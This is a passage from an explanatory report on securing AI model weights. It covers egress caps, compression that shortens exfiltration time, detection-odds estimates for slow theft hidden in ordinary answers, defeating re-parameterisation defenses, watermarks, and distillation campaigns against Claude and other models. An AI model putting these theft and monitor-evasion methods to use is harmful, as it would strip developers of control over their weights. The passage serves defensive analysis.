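The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, runs outside the protected area and attempts the customer's problem. It then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether a certain step is correct. A large model inside, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The machine inside can generate the same questions by running its own copy of Haiku on the same prompt, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave. For competition mathematics, an Opus answer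 averages 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, and the ten bits are about 0.0006 of that.

This method often fails. Rinberg and colleagues tested it on problems that Opus solves and Haiku alone does not. After the ten answers, Haiku solved between 23 and 72% of these problems on easier tests, though the highest figure comes from only 12 problems, and between 7 and 38% on harder ones. Much of that gain may come from giving Haiku more time to think. When Haiku answered its own questions, it still solved 19% of the problems in a set of school mathematics, compared with 23% when Opus answered. In competition mathematics it did better without Opus, solving 11% rather than 7%. Opus's answers made a clearer difference in geometry, where they raised the share from 28 to 37%.

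The copying time with compression is the size of the model divided by the compressed daily traffic. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of text per day, the measured ratios give the following:

| What happens to outgoing text | Compression ratio | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 day |
| gzip | 0.33 | 3 days |
| Arithmetic coding with a small model | 0.18 | 6 days |
| The same with subject adapters | 0.09 | 11 days |
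| Brief rewriting, then arithmetic coding | about 0.03 | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always sufficed | 0.004 | 250 days |

Rinberg's figures are rounder and sometimes lower, such as 20 days for rewriting. The rows are not strictly comparable because the adapters were tested on general conversation and the rewriting on mathematics and code.

Rinberg says the last row isn't achievable yet because a company cannot sell answers that are right only some of the time. Rinberg and colleagues suggest trying the questions first and using rewriting or lossless compression when they fail. The answers that need this fallback then account for most of the data sent. Suppose ten bits suffice for half of all answers and the other half are compressed to a ratio of 0.1. The overall ratio is then about 0.05, and the thief needs 20 days, far fewer than 250. Compression available today therefore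 turns a one-day theft into one of a week or two, but it requires running an additional model on every answer.

### A draft standard with a physical cap

Companies that want to defend against governments need more time than that. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each describes the strongest attacker that a company at that level can probably stop.

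| Level | Attacker | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations of the most capable cyber institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

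Anthropic intends ASL-3 to protect only against attackers below the fourth level. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, the company says that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop nation-state attackers who use novel techniques.

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, published a first draft of what the top level would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) places the machines that hold the weights in "Weight Enclaves". These are isolated areas, each within a single building, inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, because an attacker who has taken over a server may be able to reconfigure a limit set in software. Even if all the other protections fail, such as traffic monitoring,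 the hardware limit should still make the theft take too long to be worthwhile.

The draft gives no figure for the cap and leaves each company to calculate it from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The cap would have to be small because an operation can last years. For the theft of a 10 TB model to take five years, the cap would be about 5.5 GB per day, or half a megabit per second. That would allow 2.7 billion uncompressed tokens a day at two bytes per token.

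Thiergart and colleagues say this approach requires a model much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Otherwise, a company needs other controls. Rinberg estimates that a commercial chatbot service sends out roughly one model's worth of text every day, which is too much to meet this condition. The draft avoids the problem by focusing mainly on AI companies that use their models for internal research and so have no outside customers to supply. Researchers can also reduce the outflow by deleting the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by having the protected model write only a plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

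Small private additions to a public model fail the condition more clearly. Rinberg considers a team that runs an open-weight model with its own 100 MB adapter and produces 1 GB of output a day. Only the adapter is secret, and it could leave the data center in 2.4 hours at that rate.

The draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's current security chief, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and several Anthropic employees as contributors, but say that they do not necessarily endorse it. Anthropic has tried out part of the idea. In May 2026, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to move some systems that answer requests into isolated environments soon.

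### Routes around the cap

An egress limit counts bytes on network connections, so it can't stop someone from carrying the file out on a disk. Employees are the obvious risk, and Anthropic relies on other controls for them. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. ASL-3 is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

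Developers also have to move weights themselves, because a new model must get from the machines that trained it to every data center that serves it. Each of those transfers involves about as much data as a theft would. A company can exempt them from the cap, but a thief can try to use the exemption. The SL5 draft allows no exemptions and requires anything over the limit to leave on encrypted disks, which must also be guarded. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may prevent training a model across several distant sites, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data constantly.

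A patient thief can stay below the cap by hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, and checking the answers is the only defence against that. A cap also does not prevent people from using a model they have no right to use, as the contractors did in 2026, or from training another model on its output. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft of the weights to become more attractive as it closes those other routes.

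### The dispute over cloud partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude from their own clouds, so copies of the weights are in data centers that Anthropic does not run. In November 2025 a critic outside the company argued publicly that this broke Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments. In version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic promised that ASL-3 models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

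The critic reasoned that the three cloud companies could have such teams, and that a team with an executive's backing would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude, so extracting the weights would not be very difficult. An egress limit would not help, because the people who run a data center can unplug a machine or change its network. The critic put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%, but objected that Anthropic had promised something it could not deliver.

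Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that ASL-3 protections cover all the company's deployments, including those with cloud partners, and declined to discuss particular partnerships. A later reply cited the clause that excludes sophisticated insiders. A second Anthropic employee also said the scenario was out of scope, arguing that an insider is anyone with authorised access, whichever company employs them. The critic answered that nearly everyone else who reads the policy takes "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

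The second employee clarified that "sophisticated insiders" meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Under that definition, cloud company staff who can only access the machines would be in scope after all. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them, but admitted to not knowing all the details. Another participant defended the cloud companies, pointing out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of success.

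The SL5 draft supports the critic on this last point. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of current AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their security features are meant to withstand. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on who counts as an insider. If cloud staff do, the company kept to the wording of its promise but left a gap that few readers would have noticed. If they don't, whether it kept the promise depends on its partners' controls, which the public cannot inspect. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires "equivalent" controls from partners. Its examples include access approvals, audit logs and protection against insiders, but not egress limits.

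The second employee offered to push for clearer wording in the next version. Version 3.0 replaced the policy in February 2026. According to that month's risk report, Anthropic had found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid. The report still includes corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 should stop. It defines sophisticated insiders in almost the same words as before but doesn't specify whether they include a cloud company's employees. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical security to its goals because it is building more data centers of its own. The weights will also remain in its partners' buildings for as long as those partners sell Claude.

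## How small stolen weights could be made

The copying times in the last section assume that the file leaves the data center at its normal size. A thief can compress it much further than a company serving the model to customers could, because the thief can unpack the file before using it and train the model further to repair the damage.

In a 2024 workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika estimated that weights could be made up to 16 times smaller "with minimal trade-offs". In January 2026 they published a longer study with Rivera and Hendrycks that gives a range of 16 to 100 times. They measure the reduction from 16 bits per weight, so a 16-fold reduction leaves one bit per weight and a 100-fold reduction leaves 0.16.

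### Two small models, compressed and repaired

Brown and colleagues ran their main test on two open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They compressed each to three sizes, trained it further, and tested it on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on 57 subjects. They also measured the loss (lower is better) on ordinary web text, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the actual next token.

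| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction | MMLU score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | – | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | – | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 3.22 |

A model with random weights scores about 26 on MMLU, hardly better than guessing. The small model therefore kept nearly all of its MMLU ability at 1.15 bits, while the larger one lost about half at 1.5 bits. But even the small model got worse at predicting text. At 1.15 bits its loss rose by 0.41, so it typically gave the right next token only two-thirds of the probability it had given before.

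The repair trained Qwen2-1.5B on a billion tokens but Qwen2-7B on only 50 million, a twentieth as many for a model with nearly five times as many weights. A thief with more money might do better with the larger model, but the experiment doesn't show how much better. The Center for AI Safety, where some of the researchers work, covered the study in ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. According to the newsletter, the small model's repair used one 7,000th of the 7 trillion tokens in its original training and gave "similar performance". That description is fair for the MMLU scores at 1.15 and 2.03 bits but too generous for smaller sizes.

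Repair also helped less where the compression was mild. At 1.15 bits, the small model scored 23.5 on MMLU when compressed with AQLM, an existing method, which is no better than chance. It scored 54.9 with compression followed by repair. On the 7-billion-weight model at 3.01 bits, AQLM scored 65.6 and compression followed by repair scored 65.5. These measurements support a 14-fold reduction for one small model, judged mainly by one test, but not the claim of "minimal trade-offs" at 16-fold for the larger one.

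### Where the hundred-fold figure comes from

The top of the range comes from a test on Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Brown and colleagues compressed it to as little as 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, and found that the unpacked weights were still close to the originals. They measured closeness by the average squared difference between old and new weights, which is also small when the weights themselves are small. This measure doesn't show whether the model can still answer a question, and they lacked the computing resources to run full evaluations.

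There is a theoretical reason for doubt. Whether a weight is positive or negative takes one bit to record, and Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, found that the signs in three trained networks look almost exactly like coin tosses, so a compressor finds no pattern to exploit. Suppose a file spends only $R$ bits on each sign. Information theory then sets a minimum share $D$ of signs that must come out wrong:

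$$-D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D) = 1-R.$$

If each sign is stored in half a bit, at least 11% of the signs will be wrong. At 0.1 bits per sign, the minimum is 32%, compared with 50% for pure guessing. These figures assume that no bits are spent on the sizes of the weights. However, the bound counts every sign equally, and the sign of a weight close to zero hardly matters. The largest of the three networks also had only 1.1 billion weights, so a 70-billion-weight model could have more structure.

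*QMoE* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) compressed a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights from 3,142 GB to 158.6 GB, about 0.8 bits per weight, in less than a day on one GPU. The average could fall below one bit because almost 89% of the weights rounded to zero, and a zero needs no sign. The model's loss rose from 1.18 to 1.26, or 6.7%, without any retraining to repair the damage. Loss rose more in two smaller models of the same family, by 15% with 7 billion weights and 9% with 26 billion, which fits the idea that bigger models compress more easily. However, these models have an older design that fills in blanks in a text, and the paper judged the compressed model by loss alone.

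Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that compressing a model after training does more damage the more data it was trained on, which works against the thief. They fitted this on more than 465 training runs, none with a model above 1.7 billion weights. Size and training data grow together in leading models, and nobody has shown which of the two has the larger effect on compression at a trillion weights.

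The facts a model stores also limit how small its weights can be made. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that its test models can memorise 3.5 to 3.6 bits of text per weight, and it cites earlier work that put the figure near 2. If a model holds 2 bits of facts per weight, a file with 0.5 bits per weight can carry at most a quarter of them, and one with 0.1 bits at most a twentieth. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on increasingly obscure facts and found that skills such as reasoning fit into fewer weights each year, while factual knowledge does not. Repair can restore some facts, because the unpacked model has as many weights as the original and can learn from public text again. Anything the model learned from the developer's private data would be harder to replace.

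### What a multiple-choice score can miss

MMLU asks a model to choose among four answers, and testers commonly score it by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability. *ProQuant* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of scoring can greatly understate the damage done by heavy compression. The researchers compressed the experts of Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, to an average of 2 bits per weight using several methods. With one method, PMQ, the average score on five tests scored by likelihood fell only from 75.9 to 72.8. On six other tests, where the model had to write out its answers, the average fell from 80.9 to 49.7, and its score in competition mathematics fell from 95.4 to 12.8.

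Their own method did far better. At 1.5 bits it still scored 86.0 in mathematics, though its score fell from 55.1 to 32.8 on graduate-level science questions and from 63.0 to 46.7 on a test of using software tools. A model that can still do school mathematics may therefore have lost much of what made it worth stealing.

Models that reason at length before answering can also fail in ways that multiple-choice tests would miss. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that at 2 bits, models with 8 and 32 billion weights got stuck in loops, never reached an answer, or found one and then failed to stop. The paper tested running the critical steps on the 16-bit weights as a remedy, but a thief with only the compressed file doesn't have those weights. Further training might fix these faults, but Brown and colleagues did not test long reasoning.

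### The defender's estimate

Brown and colleagues also calculated how compression changes the odds of a slow theft, in which a thief who has broken into the servers smuggles the weights out inside ordinary answers. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits, or 3.6 TB, and a usable outflow of 0.6 GB a day. With a compression factor $c$ and a daily chance $p$ of detection, the time and the chance of going unnoticed are

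$$t = \frac{3{,}600\ \text{GB}}{c \times 0.6\ \text{GB per day}}, \qquad P = (1-p)^t.$$

Without compression the copy takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. At $p = 0.1\%$ the thief goes unnoticed for that long with a probability of $0.999^{6000}$, about 0.2%. The researchers' 32-fold compression cuts the time to about 190 days and raises the probability to about 83%. The same arithmetic gives the odds at the other levels of compression:

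| Bits per weight | Days | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| 4 (ordinary quantization) | 1,500 | 22% |
| 3.01 (Qwen2-7B lost 5 points on MMLU) | 1,129 | 32% |
| 1.15 (Qwen2-1.5B lost 1.6 points) | 431 | 65% |
| 0.5 (the researchers' 32-fold case) | 188 | 83% |
| 0.1 (extrapolated) | 38 | 96% |

Much of the jump from 0.2% comes from the choice of starting point, since any thief would at least use ordinary quantization. If the company already stores its 1.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each, as Moonshot AI does with most of K3, the file starts at 0.9 TB, and shrinking it to half a bit per weight makes it 8 times smaller.

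The 0.6 GB a day is the product of three guesses: the thief controls 200,000 accounts, each receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that text can carry weights. Halving any of them doubles the time the theft takes. With 20,000 accounts, the compressed theft would take over five years and have a 15% chance of going unnoticed. An egress limit of 1 TB a day would not slow this thief, who uses less than a thousandth of it. If the same machines also send images, the outflow grows about fiftyfold, and even the uncompressed file could be stolen in about 118 days. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the servers that hold a language model's weights separate from those that assemble images, audio or video for customers.

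The detection rate matters as much as the compression. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which means a company would take 1,000 days on average to notice the theft. They call this value "highly situational", and they keep it constant however active the thief is. They also leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the company's own servers, which its staff might notice. At 1% a day, the 190-day theft would go unnoticed only 15% of the time. If the company took a month on average to notice, that figure would be about 0.2%, as low as for the uncompressed theft in the original estimate.

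The size of the model is also a guess. Leading companies do not disclose how many weights their closed models have, and Li's estimates, which infer the number from a model's factual knowledge, could be too high or too low by a factor of three. For an estimate of 1.8 trillion weights, that changes the 190 days to a range of 63 to 563 days.

### Making the weights harder to compress or reassemble

Brown and colleagues tried three defenses that act on the weights. One was to train a model so that its weights have less in common with each other and so compress less well. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on 100 million tokens, and the compressed file was 3 to 10% larger for the same error. The increase was noisy and most consistent at the smallest sizes. In the estimate above, a 10% larger file adds about 19 days to the theft of weights compressed 32-fold and lowers the chance of going unnoticed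 from 83% to 81%.

They next examined a defense that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. Since different sets of weights can define the same model, the company can switch to a new, equivalent set at regular intervals. The model's answers stay the same, but pieces of the file stolen before and after a switch no longer fit together. When the researchers attacked this defense, they found that a thief can convert the different versions back to a common form, and they restored one layer of a Qwen model to working order with only tens of training steps. Recovering every layer at once was much harder. Adding noise to the weights raised the thief's error by nearly half and lowered performance on MMLU by 6%, but a competent thief could filter that noise out. They concluded that the defense is insufficient on its own.

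### Marking the weights

The remaining defense helps trace a theft rather than hinder it. The company makes tiny changes to some of the weights that together encode a hidden message, called a watermark. Brown and colleagues hid 128 bits in a single layer, enough to record when and where that copy was running. Writing the watermark took a tenth of a second on one GPU. After 1.2 million tokens of further training, fewer than 3% of the raw bits had flipped, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

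That was a mild test, because the repair of Qwen2-1.5B used a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many. The researchers did not check whether the mark survives the compression their own thief would apply, or deliberate attempts to remove it. Their scheme builds on a 2017 method that, according to *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), an attacker can defeat by overwriting the mark.

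A newer watermark has passed tougher tests. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, designed it for companies that hand weights to many licensees and want to know whose copy leaked. Each copy carries its own code, which the owner can read from the weights or infer from the answers to secret prompts. Across five mixture-of-experts models:

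- Rounding the marked weights to 3 bits left every code readable from the weights under all three compression methods tried, and 2 bits did so under two of them.
- When several licensees averaged their copies to blur the codes, the owner could still name at least one culprit. With 10,000 licensees, the best of the five code designs tested did this every time for groups of up to 20.
- Through text answers alone, the owner recovered 234 of 240 complete codes.
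- Random noise strong enough to hide the code in the older models made them much worse at predicting text.

The marked models kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on average, though one lost nearly five points in school mathematics. A company that runs its model in several partners' data centers could use such codes to learn which one a leak came from. But Liu and colleagues did not go below 2 bits per weight, which is larger than the sizes in the theft estimate, and their further training lasted only 300 steps of two texts each. The owner also needs access to a suspect copy's weights or answers, which a thief who runs the model in private does not provide.

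## Copying a model without its file: distillation and retraining

Egress limits and watermarks protect the weight file, but a rival may be able to copy the model without that file. The rival can distill the model by training a new one on the original's answers, or repeat the original training if the developer has published enough of the details.

### How answers carry skill

Distillation is an old and common technique. According to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*, it goes back to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team trained a small classifier on labels from a larger one. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the usual names for the two models, teacher and student. Hugging Face's 2019 student model, DistilBERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than its teacher and kept 97% of its performance. In October 2024, OpenAI was still giving customers instructions for distilling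 its leading models. The current dispute is over rivals who distill models without permission.

Training on a teacher's answers works like training on any other text. At each token, the student's weights shift slightly to make the teacher's actual choice more probable. If the teacher picks token $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the student gives it probability $q_i$, the student's average loss is

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i,$$

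which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In the weather example, the teacher gives "sunny", "cold" and "strange" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A student that treats the three words as equally likely has an average loss of 1.10. A student that matches the teacher has a loss of 0.83, and no other set of probabilities does better.

Customers see only the chosen words, so they need many answers to estimate the probabilities behind them. Over 1,000 answers, the share of "cold" typically lands within about 1.4 percentage points of the true 24.5%. A provider that disclosed every token's score would reveal the exact probabilities in one reply. In 2024 researchers showed that a model's last layer could be recovered from scores disclosed through its API, the interface programs use to query it.

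A rival copying a model mostly wants its skills, and long answers teach more of them than short ones. The final answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is at most ten bits of information. A worked solution of a thousand tokens gives the student model a thousand examples of what to do next, and some of those steps apply to other problems. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that developers need large amounts of high-quality training data and can generate it automatically by prompting another model.

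Copiers therefore highly value the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In an October 2026 post, Anthropic called transcripts of this reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers (quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*). The leading American companies now hide most of this text from customers.

OpenAI tested how much hiding a model's reasoning protects against distillation and published the results in November 2026, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained copies of one student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the use of tools. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026),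 the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the other copy did better with less. OpenAI takes this as support for hiding the reasoning. The result also suggests that a student can learn a good deal from the visible output alone.

A teacher can also correct the student's own attempts, which is called on-policy distillation. When Alibaba compared methods for its Qwen3 models, this one brought a student to 74.4% on AIME 2024, against 55.0% for training on the teacher's finished answers. It took a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, would have needed. Alibaba could compare the two models' full probabilities because it owned both. A customer of a closed model can't do that, but can ask the model to grade the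 student's work against a list of criteria.

Even a student that learns well remains a different model, because the loss compares only outputs and doesn't pull the student's weights towards the teacher's. The student also learns to agree with the teacher only on the kinds of question the copier asked, so it may not learn the teacher's refusals. A copier who asks only about programming never shows the student how the teacher turns down a request for help with a weapon. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn about distilled models that lack the original's safeguards. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, notes many cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse.

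### The campaigns that US agencies describe

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was likely aware. Anthropic has also published its own counts for four of the six companies.

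| Company | What it sought, according to the agencies | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, legal work and writing for its R1 and V3 models, from late 2024 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Programming and mathematics for Kimi models including K2 and K3, from mid-2025 | over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Programming and customer service for Qwen, in late 2025 | over 28.8 million |
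| MiniMax | Reasoning and programming for its M2 model, in late 2025 | over 13 million |
| StepFun | Programming and agent functions for Step 4, from late 2025 to early 2026 | – |
| Z.AI | Step-by-step reasoning, by mid-2026 | – |

The agencies allege that the companies bought access from resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, they say, the companies' software switched to another.

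For each company, the agencies list the models it copied from and the skills it wanted. They give no account records, traffic samples or output comparisons that an outsider could check, and some entries are puzzling. The list for DeepSeek covers late 2024 to mid-2025 but includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek was still updating V3 that autumn, so the agencies may have meant later versions and given the wrong period. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI allows anyone to build on.

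The agencies also conclude from the scale of the copying that distillation is the core of these companies' development, "not a supplement". Scale alone doesn't establish that. Alibaba trained even its small Qwen2-1.5B model on 7 trillion tokens, so billions of tokens are few by comparison. They could still matter a great deal in the last stages of training, where developers use much less text to teach reasoning and tool use.

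### Anthropic's evidence

The DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax counts come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and total over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Alibaba count comes from a letter of 10 June, seen by Reuters and described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts.

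Divided evenly, the Alibaba traffic comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. An egress limit would not have caught it either. Even at 5,000 tokens per exchange, the whole campaign would amount to 288 GB of text, or about 6 GB a day, all leaving the data center as ordinary answers to customers. The pattern across accounts reveals a campaign, such as thousands of variations on one prompt that all target the same narrow skill.

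Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that saw the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and details in the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

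These details are hard to explain as normal use, but Anthropic has not published the records behind them. It also sells a competing product and used the announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

### Denials and doubts

Most of the denials have come from the Chinese government. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce responded to the American charge that Moonshot AI had distilled US models to build Kimi K3. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the response under the title *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. CSET notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both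 countries.

The ministry also called September's advisory "groundless" and spoke of double standards. Moonshot AI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. The state-run newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

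The double-standards charge has some basis. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model. However, Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so using it did not require fraudulent accounts.

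The argument over K3 began within days of its launch on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable model through an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing it. A screenshot circulated in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had proposed egress limits, found that K3 did this in a notable share of its answers.

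The name a model gives itself is weak evidence of how it was trained, since conversations with Claude are all over the internet and may end up in anyone's training data. Another possible explanation is that Claude wrote some of the answers that seemed to come from K3. Anthropic wrote in its October post that some queries to Kimi models had been passed on to Claude, and this may also have been happening in July. Since 27 July, anyone with the hardware has been able to rule this out by running the published weights.

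*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers quickly pointed to the lack of published evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. According to Lawfare, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". Ball's opinion has some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies complaining. Lambert considers counts of exchanges a crude measure because fitting another model's answers into a training process is itself a research problem.

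The evidence that Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a large scale is fairly strong. No one outside Moonshot knows how much those answers contributed to K3.

### Unreliable answers as a defense

The three agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, a provider can vary its answers, shorten the reasoning, reach correct results by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also send suspects to a weaker model without telling them, or add controlled noise to the outputs, which makes extraction harder but lowers answer quality.

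A student model trained on worse answers will learn worse behavior, so the idea is sound where the copier can't tell good answers from bad. But in mathematics and programming, a copier can check results automatically and discard the failures. The agencies report that these campaigns include quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. Varying the method used to reach a correct answer may hinder copying even less, because a student can learn from several correct methods.

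Countermeasures also affect honest customers. The warning signs include round-the-clock use without idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their limits at once. A company processing its archive overnight, or a researcher repeating a benchmark, produces much the same pattern. If the provider then changes its answers, the customer cannot tell whether the cause is chance, an update or a false suspicion. An audit like Parikh's could not distinguish a secret switch to a weaker model from a host that serves the wrong one. The agencies recommend telling AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but this helps only those the provider has identified.

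Blocking a request openly harms repeatability less, because the customer at least knows that something happened. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards, including a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, had cut the reasoning tokens copiers obtained by a factor of 10 to 100. The classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to single requests, a service with 100 million requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

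In November, OpenAI used automated attacks to measure a similar improvement. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

None of this stops someone from buying records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Foreign developers have been doing this, according to Tom's Hardware. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they raise the cost or lower the quality of the resulting models.

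### Running the training again

Someone who wants the same model, and not merely a similar one, would have to repeat its training. A published weight file is only the end product, and nobody can work back from it to the steps that produced it. Training normally starts from random weights $w_0$ and repeats one operation many thousands of times. At each step the program takes the next batch of training text, $B_t$, and works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient, $g$). It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, with $\eta$ as the step size,

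$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t, B_t).$$

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the order of the data affects the final model. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and two training examples, one pulling it towards 2 and the other towards 6. Each step moves the weight halfway to the example's target. If the example with target 2 comes first, the weight moves to 1 and then to 3.5. In the other order, it moves to 3 and then to 2.5.

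So a full recipe has to include the order of the data, along with the ingredients Hatta lists, such as the code, the data and the hardware. Kimi K3's published files do not even include its training text.

Even the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, from October 2024, does not require developers to release the training data. According to Hatta, it requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The definition makes this compromise because privacy and copyright law often prevent developers from sharing the text. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy consider it too weak. Training on equivalent data will also not produce identical weights.

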